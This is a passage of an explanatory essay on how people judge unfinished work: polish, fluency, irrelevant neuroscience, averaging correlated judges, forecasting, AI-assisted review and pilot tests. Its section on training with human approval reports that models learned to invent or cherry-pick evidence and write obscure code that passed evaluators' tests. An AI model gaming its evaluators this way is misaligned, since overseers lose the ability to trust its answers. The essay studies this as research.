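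Then some of the programmers start using a tool that tidies their code, and neatness is no longer correlated with success. The accuracy of the reviewer who relied mainly on neatness falls from 0.38 to 0.19, although she judges exactly as before. The accuracy of the reviewer with the best weights falls only from 0.63 to 0.57.

If the judge simply adds up the cues and knows nothing else that is useful, the lens model gives an equation:

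accuracy = matching × consistency × predictability.

Predictability is the correlation between the outcome and the best possible weighted sum of the cues. Consistency measures how closely the judge keeps to her weights from case to case. Matching is the correlation between the predictions her weights would give and those from the best weights. For the perfectly consistent reviewer with reversed weights, matching is 0.6, so her accuracy is 0.6 × 1 × 0.63 = 0.38.

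Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks (249 in the version published in 2008). The average accuracy was a correlation of 0.55, which accounts for 30% of the variation in outcomes and corresponds to picking the better of two cases about 69% of the time. Matching averaged 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Accuracy may be somewhat higher than this, because measurement error usually weakens correlations and, according to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier summaries didn't correct for it properly.

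An accuracy of 0.55 is much better than reviewers managed with research proposals or business plans. The tasks were probably easier, because a predictability of 0.79 means the cues could account for 62% of the variation in outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's matching and consistency were about as good in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones. If the visible features of a research proposal have a predictability of only 0.3, equally skilled judges would therefore have an accuracy of about 0.81 × 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.19.

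People also weighted cues less accurately when there were more of them. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. A proposal or a code change has dozens of visible features, so a judge has many chances to weight one wrongly.

### When is polish a fair cue?

Relying on polish is often reasonable, because people who are careful about the substance of their work tend to be careful about its presentation too. Relying on fluency, the ease with which people take something in, is often reasonable as well. Psychologists often study fluency by repeating statements, which makes them easier to process. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition made statements seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting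 for the bias from small studies. A repeated statement would therefore seem truer than a comparable new one about 60% of the time.

Hassan and Barber (2021) note in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that fluency and truth often go together outside the laboratory. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated statements more makes people more accurate when the source is usually but not always right. Suppose a colleague answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. If yes and no are equally likely, her answer has an 80% chance of being right. If she gives the same answer on two separate occasions, the chance rises to 94%. Repetition provides no evidence only when it is unrelated to truth, as when an experimenter randomly picks which statements to show twice.

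Polish can lose its value in the same way if it becomes easy to produce. A well-organized proposal used to require a person with the skill to organize it, but now an applicant with a vague idea can ask a language model to write it up.

### Choosing the best-looking of 100

Polish also misleads people when they pick a winner from many candidates. Suppose a judge scores 100 items, and each score is the item's quality plus its polish. Quality and polish are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

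The highest of 100 values from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, so the top score averages 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 points above the mean. Quality and polish each contribute about 1.8 of those points. If the standard deviation of polish doubles to 2, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = 2.24 and the top score averages 5.6 points above the mean. Quality now contributes a fifth of that, or 1.1 points.

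| Polish | Quality of the best-looking item | Polish of the best-looking item |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to quality, same spread | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unrelated to quality, double the spread | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Correlation of 0.5 with quality, same spread | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The highest-quality item averages 2.5, so the judge loses some quality in all three cases by choosing on looks, but she loses much less when polish is a fair cue to quality. Even in the worst case, the item she picks is better than about 87% of the items, so choosing the best-looking item is far better than choosing at random. The greater danger is that she will expect too much of the item she picks, as the Stanford reviewers did with AI research proposals that had each beaten hundreds of others on paper.

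In this example, polish that takes little effort does the most harm when only some people use it. If everyone's work becomes equally polished, polish no longer affects the ranking, so the item that looks best is also the best one.

### Fluent speakers and persuasive founders

Experimenters measure how much weight people give a surface feature by changing only that feature. *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) compared two videos of one instructor giving the same 22-minute lecture. She was confident and deliberate in one video, but hesitant in the other, where she seemed uninterested. Students rated her more highly in the confident version, but they didn't consistently do better on a test after watching it.

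There is less consistent evidence that fluent lecturing also makes students feel they have learned more. Carpenter's group found this effect in a 2013 experiment. In the 2016 study, which used a much longer video, students who saw the confident version weren't more confident overall about how much they had learned. But Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues did find the effect in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, and Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that fluency in online lectures could bias both students' sense of their own learning and their ratings of the instructor. Fluency didn't reliably improve learning in any of these studies. This supports one explanation of why Harvard's physics students felt they had learned more from polished lectures.

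Experiments like these show that people use a cue, but not that they are wrong to use it outside the experiment. An instructor who stumbles through an ordinary lecture may not know the subject, but the instructor in Carpenter's videos was acting, so the hesitation had nothing to do with knowledge.

Investors' reactions to startup pitches can be compared with how the companies later perform. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma used software to measure the facial expressions, tone of voice and wording in founders' pitch videos. Founders who came across as passionate and warm were more likely to get funding, but among funded companies, theirs did worse.

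In the example with 100 items, the more polished of two items with the same total score must have lower quality. Similarly, if investors gave delivery too much weight, the funded companies with skilled speakers would do worse. If investors had given delivery the weight it deserved, the funded companies with the warmest founders should have done at least as well as the others. Delivery could deserve some weight, since founders also have to persuade customers and recruits, but these investors seem to have given it too much.

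### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

Irrelevant material can also make written work seem better. A 2008 experiment led by the psychologist Deena Weisberg tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining someone else's point of view. The bad one restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain it any better.

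*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results for 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, but novices and students rated bad explanations higher when they contained neuroscience. Neuroscience didn't raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and they rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

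People do rate explanations higher when they include irrelevant neuroscience, but the effect is small. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments and found an average increase of 0.25 standard deviations. At that average, an explanation with irrelevant neuroscience would get a higher rating than an equally good one without it about 57% of the time. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller. Results vary so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a decrease of 0.22 standard deviations to an increase of 0.72. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was or reached a jury verdict, so irrelevant neuroscience may make an explanation more satisfying without changing the reader's decision.

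Adding a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* found that they even prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing being explained. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated the effects of length and neuroscience in a study of 322 people. Each made explanations more satisfying, so length can't fully explain the appeal of neuroscience. When another 255 people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they usually chose the good one, but not when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

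Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people, from school pupils to neuroscience professors. The less expertise people had, the more the irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings. The researchers were more surprised by how little people preferred real explanations to restatements. On a scale from −3 to 3, real explanations averaged 0.89 and restatements 0.20, and even some experienced academics gave restatements two or three points.

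Mathematics can have a similar effect. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. He added a sentence with an equation to one of them, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols referred to nothing in the abstract.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
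|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The average gain has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8 points, so the equation could have changed which of two similar abstracts was rated higher, but it wouldn't have made up for a terrible abstract. Eriksson paid participants from an online labor market 50 cents each and relied on their self-reported degrees, so the participants may have been less careful than a real committee.

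Experience of reading research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Being able to tell that the added material is irrelevant does seem to help, but that takes knowledge of neuroscience in one case and mathematics in the other. A failure to spot irrelevant material can't explain why NLP specialists apparently favored ideas with more mathematics, since the mathematics was relevant and the specialists could presumably follow it.

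### Training AI models on human approval

Developers can select among a language model's answers millions of times. In a common method, people rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people overvalue a confident tone, training can make the language model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

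In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously or with great authority. Crowdworkers then looked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers more carefully. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answers were assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68, although good answers may have sounded more assertive.

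The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, but the crowdworkers reported about as many errors in those as in simpler answers. In lens model terms, the crowdworkers gave too much weight to assertiveness and too little to complexity. Their overall opinion of an answer also affected how factual they judged it to be. When the experimenters paired a question with an answer to a different question, crowdworkers called the answer less factual, though its facts hadn't changed.

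A year later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model on approval affected the people who judged its answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers used two different reward models for the question task.

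| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers barely became more correct. After the models were trained with the specialized reward model, evaluators judged their answers less accurately than random guessing would have. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story. Their programs became harder to read. More of the faulty programs also passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote, which isn't surprising, because the training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, and evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

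Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for this experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models saw the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training saw only the beginning of the story, which was so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. It couldn't learn to be right, and the reward models couldn't check whether it was, so it could earn more reward only by sounding more persuasive.

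Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with complete stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from using complete stories. They didn't repeat the other two versions or the tests with human evaluators.

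The original experiment is still good evidence that people in a hurry believe persuasive false arguments, but ordinary training produces such arguments less readily than the experiment suggests. When the reward model has enough information to identify a correct answer, being correct may be the easiest way to get a high score. With unfinished work, a judge often lacks that information even after reading every word, because it depends on what happens later.

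### Length and style in newer ratings

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyzed 128,317 votes from the summers of 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Accuracy mattered more to users than any other feature, but length mattered a lot too. An answer one standard deviation longer than another (very roughly three times as long) would win 60% of the time if the two were otherwise alike. An answer with a perfect accuracy score would beat one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time.

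The comparison probably makes users look more superficial than they were. A language model scored the accuracy of every answer, and when the researchers grouped its scores into low, medium and high, a second model agreed with it on about 81% of answers. Errors in the scores make accuracy look less important to users than it was. Users may also have chosen longer answers because they wanted the extra detail, which would not be a mistake. Fradkin and colleagues found that preferences for length and formatting differ widely between people.

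Some people may value longer answers without fully reading them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of AI answers to health questions, participants were more likely to scan the longer answers than to read them in full, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer answers. The study had only 11 participants, so this is only weak evidence.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied the lens model to ratings of 29,347 AI answers from late 2023. The 1,396 raters had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Their ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and the wording of refusals as with simple text measurements meant to capture those qualities.

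One possible reason is that people don't know what sways them, and another is that a formula can't measure creativity very well. Chen and colleagues found some support for the second. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong in it. Participants also had some insight into their taste for length, since those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. The median answer was only 57 words long, so a longer one may often have been more useful.

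### Overlooking plain work

Judges who reward polish will also reject good work that lacks it. In the example with 100 items, suppose the best one has a quality of 2.5, but its polish is one standard deviation below average. About 14 other items will look better. If the spread of polish doubles, about 40 will look better. In both cases, a judge who shortlists the ten best-looking items would discard the best item.

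Hosking and colleagues observed this error too. Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer in them, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Simula's engineers may have made a similar mistake about system C, whose messy code turned out to be the easiest to change.

Unfinished work is especially easy to misjudge by its polish, because its author has usually had little reason to tidy it yet. A mathematician's rough notes may contain the key idea for a proof that is missing from a neatly typeset draft of the routine parts.

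A judge who knows all this might come to distrust polish too much. The code reviewer in the first example loses little accuracy by ignoring neatness, but if she counted it against a change as heavily as she ought to count it in favor, her accuracy would fall from 0.63 to 0.51. Students in Göttingen may have overreacted in this way in a classroom experiment that Väth and colleagues ran for years. On a scale from −2 to 2, the 887 students rated a good explanation 0.83 on average by itself and 0.28 with irrelevant neuroscience added. They may have been right to mark down the padding, but it didn't make the explanation any less correct. The experiment used only one explanation of each kind, so other topics might give a different result.

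Expressions of doubt have the same problem. Research reviewed in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that when an AI system's answer included an expression of uncertainty, people were more likely to check the answer and relied less on incorrect suggestions. This is useful if doubt appears mainly in wrong answers. If it appears just as often in correct ones, people will also lose confidence in good advice.

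## What makes these judgments more accurate?

A reviewer who knows that polish can mislead her still needs to know when to trust her own impression. Psychologists long disagreed about this. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment has stable regularities and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

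### Which tasks meet the conditions?

People's judgments tend to be more accurate when their work gives them reliable cues and prompt feedback. A burning building usually shows signs that it's about to collapse, and a fire commander who misreads them soon finds out. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. They predict rain and temperature better than hail, perhaps because hail is rarer and gives them less practice. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but can learn almost nothing from it, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

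Chess players have both regularities to learn and enough feedback to learn them, but most judges of unfinished work lack at least one of these. Judges of research ideas seem to lack feedback. A model trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known winners picked the better idea 77% of the time, so the descriptions contained useful regularities, but a researcher sees the results of perhaps a few projects a year. Business plans may be more like stocks, with few regularities to learn, since even programs given 566 facts about each business predicted survival poorly. More feedback might therefore make people better at judging research ideas without helping them much with business plans.

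One job can include some tasks with quick feedback and others with slow feedback. A code reviewer learns within days that a change crashed the program, but she may leave the company before an awkward storage format forces a rewrite. Kahneman and Klein think this split is normal, and that skill at one kind of task can make people overconfident about the other.

People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he made his predictions come true by spreading the disease. A grant panel could overrate its own judgment in a similar way, because the projects it funds go on to produce papers and many of those it rejects never get the chance.

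Without these conditions, feeling confident is a poor sign that a judgment is accurate. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman was convinced he could tell which candidates would make good officers. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt sure about each new candidate.

### Averaging several judges

The easiest remedy is to ask more people. In the key-pressing study, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the experts. The size of the benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, then the error of the average of n judges has variance

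s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The judges share a fraction r of the variance, which averaging does not reduce. The rest is specific to each judge, and averaging over n judges divides it by n. The table shows the result for s = 1.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

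If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.3, five judges are about as informative as 2.3 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that number above 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

The formula leaves out any bias the judges share, which averaging can't remove. Asking ten doctors instead of one wouldn't have corrected a threefold overestimate of the hospice patients' survival. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, analyzed geopolitical forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

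Panels of AI judges are cheap, but their errors are highly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between AI judges' scores on other tasks, which would limit a panel of any size to 1.4 to 2 effective votes.

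People looked more independent in Kohli's test, where their votes were equivalent to four to six independent ones. But this comparison favors people, because the test used the majority human view as the answer key. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake was scored as correct.

A manager who wants a useful second opinion should ask someone likely to make different mistakes, such as a person from another field, before the reviewers talk to each other.

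### Training and selecting forecasters

Talking can still help, because it may make each person more accurate even though it also makes their errors more alike. The Good Judgment Project tested this in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The training taught people to start from similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Over two years, participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

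For the second year, the project also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, about the top 2%, into five elite teams. The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions open for at least a month. The researchers used a scale from 0 to 2, so their scores are halved here to match those given earlier.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
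| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Elite teams | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did only slightly better than the error score of 0.25 they would have got by answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question. Forty-five minutes of training reduced error by about 8% to 9%. Working in a team helped more, and the elite teams had at most about half the error of untrained individuals.

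*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the forecasters selected for elite teams kept their advantage two years running, so their first-year success wasn't just luck. But the researchers didn't assign people to the elite teams at random, so the scores don't show how much of the advantage came from the forecasters' own skill and how much from having excellent teammates.

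These results also qualify Kahneman and Klein's view that long-term political forecasting is impossible. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters evidently had some skill at that range. That skill may not carry over to other subjects, since superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress.

Short-term questions also helped to find the best forecasters, because 85 of them had closed by the end of the first year. A grant agency that judged its reviewers by citations would wait years for a handful of outcomes per reviewer. Testing reviewers on questions with known answers would be quicker. In the key-pressing study, a single question of this kind helped to identify good forecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy.

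Training has helped reviewers of scientific papers less than it has helped forecasters. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 reviewers initially found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors in a manuscript, and short training packages produced only modest improvements. Forecasters can check the base rate for any question, but reviewers may need specific knowledge to recognize each error.

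The tournament's training targeted biases, but it seems to have worked mainly by reducing noise. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) split forecasting errors into bias, missing information and noise, and found that training, teamwork and selection improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school publication, only teamwork reduced bias. The paper's definition of noise is broad and includes all variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, so a reviewer who reliably gives extra points for a meaningless equation would count as noisy. If all the reviewers do this, averaging their scores won't remove the error.

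### Adding structure

An overall impression can affect a judge's opinion of every detail, as it did when crowdworkers rated an answer less factual because it answered the wrong question. Rating the parts separately before giving an overall verdict should limit this. For a research proposal, one reviewer could estimate how valuable the result would be if the idea worked, and another could estimate how likely the idea is to work. The Stanford reviewers often gave ideas high scores without considering whether the ideas would fail.

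A fixed formula can then combine the ratings. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used 11 test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and tried it on new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

Rating each part separately doesn't give judges knowledge they lack. The judges of the Nigerian business plans scored ten parts of each plan, and their scores still predicted almost nothing. Checklists have the same limit. One checklist did little to help code reviewers who didn't know that MD5 was unsafe.

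Shrinking forecasts towards the average also helps, as in the railway example, but people tend not to do this by themselves. Kahneman and Klein describe Julie, a student who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her university grades, most people say they will be as exceptional as her early reading, although early reading is only a rough guide to grades.

Shrinking can also change a ranking, because some scores are more reliable than others and need less of it. Suppose proposals average 5 out of 10, and two reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a correlation of 0.3. One reviewer gives proposal A a 9, while five reviewers give proposal B an average of 8. A single score deserves a weight of 0.3, and an average of five deserves 5 × 0.3/(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.68. The best guesses of what a very large panel would say are therefore

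A: 5 + 0.3 × (9 − 5) = 6.2

B: 5 + 0.68 × (8 − 5) = 7.0.

B should rank higher, although A has the better raw score.

Klein's "premortem" is a less mathematical way to correct optimism. Before a team starts a project, its members imagine that it has been a disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts. But more criticisms don't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. The thesis students who imagined everything going wrong were less optimistic about their finishing dates, but their typical error stayed large.

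### Does help from AI improve people's judgment?

AI reviewers can find many errors that people miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count how often the systems criticized sound passages, and combining their complaints would also combine these false alarms.

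In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of code, and gave them to human reviewers, who could keep, edit or delete the model's comments. Reviewers wrote more comprehensive reviews with this help than without it, but no more comprehensive than the model's own. The assisted reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those of people working alone, but fewer than the model's.

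The same critic found problems in answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Contractors who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second contractor rated such answers again without a critique. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had reported a problem. A lower rating also isn't necessarily more accurate.

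*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found less benefit in an experiment with 29 developers. The researchers planted problems in small programs and gave some reviewers a GPT-4 review that mentioned, on average, 42% of them. Reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether or not they had the AI's review. Those who had it concentrated on the lines it mentioned and found barely any planted problems beyond its list. They saved no time and felt no more confident. Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the AI's review only after finishing one's own.

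GPT-4 is long out of date, but better models may not solve this problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, the majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. The researchers tested two kinds of help. One model offered up to three possible answers with reasons, and another divided the question into smaller ones and suggested answers to most of them.

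| Kind of help | Change in accuracy, all questions | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers with reasons | −0.8 points | −16.1 points | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | +2.0 points | −14.4 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a serious loss if they are employed to catch them. The researchers didn't treat this as a randomized comparison, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the difference in corrections.

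The kind of help people get affects their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences, focusing on 280 that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. People were right 69.3% of the time alone and 73.3% when they saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found. Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning made them more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained little overall.

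Jain and colleagues also had the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and people judge the rest. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% with this split, and 91.3% when the people also saw the evidence. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff partly because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The gain also shrank once the raters had more practice, because the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

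Help can also make people more confident without improving their judgment much. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles before and after seeing an AI's prediction and explanation. They agreed with the reference answers 47% of the time before and about 50% after, but their confidence rose whether the AI's prediction was right or wrong.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial at a large AI conference in 2025, where organizers randomly chose which reviewers would receive AI feedback on their reviews. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of reviewers revised their reviews, and that the revised reviews were 80 words longer and seemed more informative to readers. Because people like long answers, this is weak evidence that the reviewers judged the papers any better.

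### Trying a small part first

A pilot, a prototype or a test run replaces some of the guessing with evidence of what happens. For example, in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), the researchers audited a collection of programs that were supposed to be correct, then looked for inputs that made them give wrong answers. This search exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit.

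A pilot is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and will be worth $400,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It's worth funding when its chance of success is above 25%. A pilot goes well for 80% of projects that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail.

| Chance of success before the pilot | After a good pilot | After a bad pilot | Most the pilot is worth |
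|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1% | $0 |
| 20% | 50% | 6% | $32,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | $10,000 |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | $0 |

At a 20% chance of success, the funder would reject the project without a pilot. With one, there is a 32% chance of a good result, which would raise the chance of success to 50% and make the project worth 0.5 × $400,000 − $100,000 = $100,000 on average. The pilot is worth up to 0.32 × $100,000 = $32,000. It would be a waste of money at 5%, where the funder would reject the project whatever the pilot's result, and at 90%, where she would fund it anyway.

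Overconfident judges will run too few pilots. A reviewer who puts the chance at 5% when it is really 20% will see no point in a pilot that is worth $32,000. Hammitt and Shlyakhter argue more generally that overconfidence leads people to underestimate the value of information, and they suggest ways to guard against it.

The Stanford researchers needed an average of 103 hours to carry out each proposal. If ten hours of work on the riskiest part would have exposed most of the failures, a pilot would have been well worth doing. But the early part of a project isn't always a good guide to the rest. At the Air Force Academy, how well a professor's students did on the calculus exam was a poor guide to how they would do in later courses. Similarly, a two-week trial of the booking system wouldn't show whether its storage format will be a problem in three years.

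A test can also be broken. The code review researchers found that the checking program in an earlier study had never run the tests for one of the study's collections of programs. Before relying on a pilot, it's sensible to try it on something known to fail.

Pilots could also make reviewers more accurate. If a funder asked reviewers how likely each pilot was to succeed before running it, and sometimes piloted proposals they had rejected, the reviewers would get prompt feedback on which proposals they had overrated and which they had underrated.
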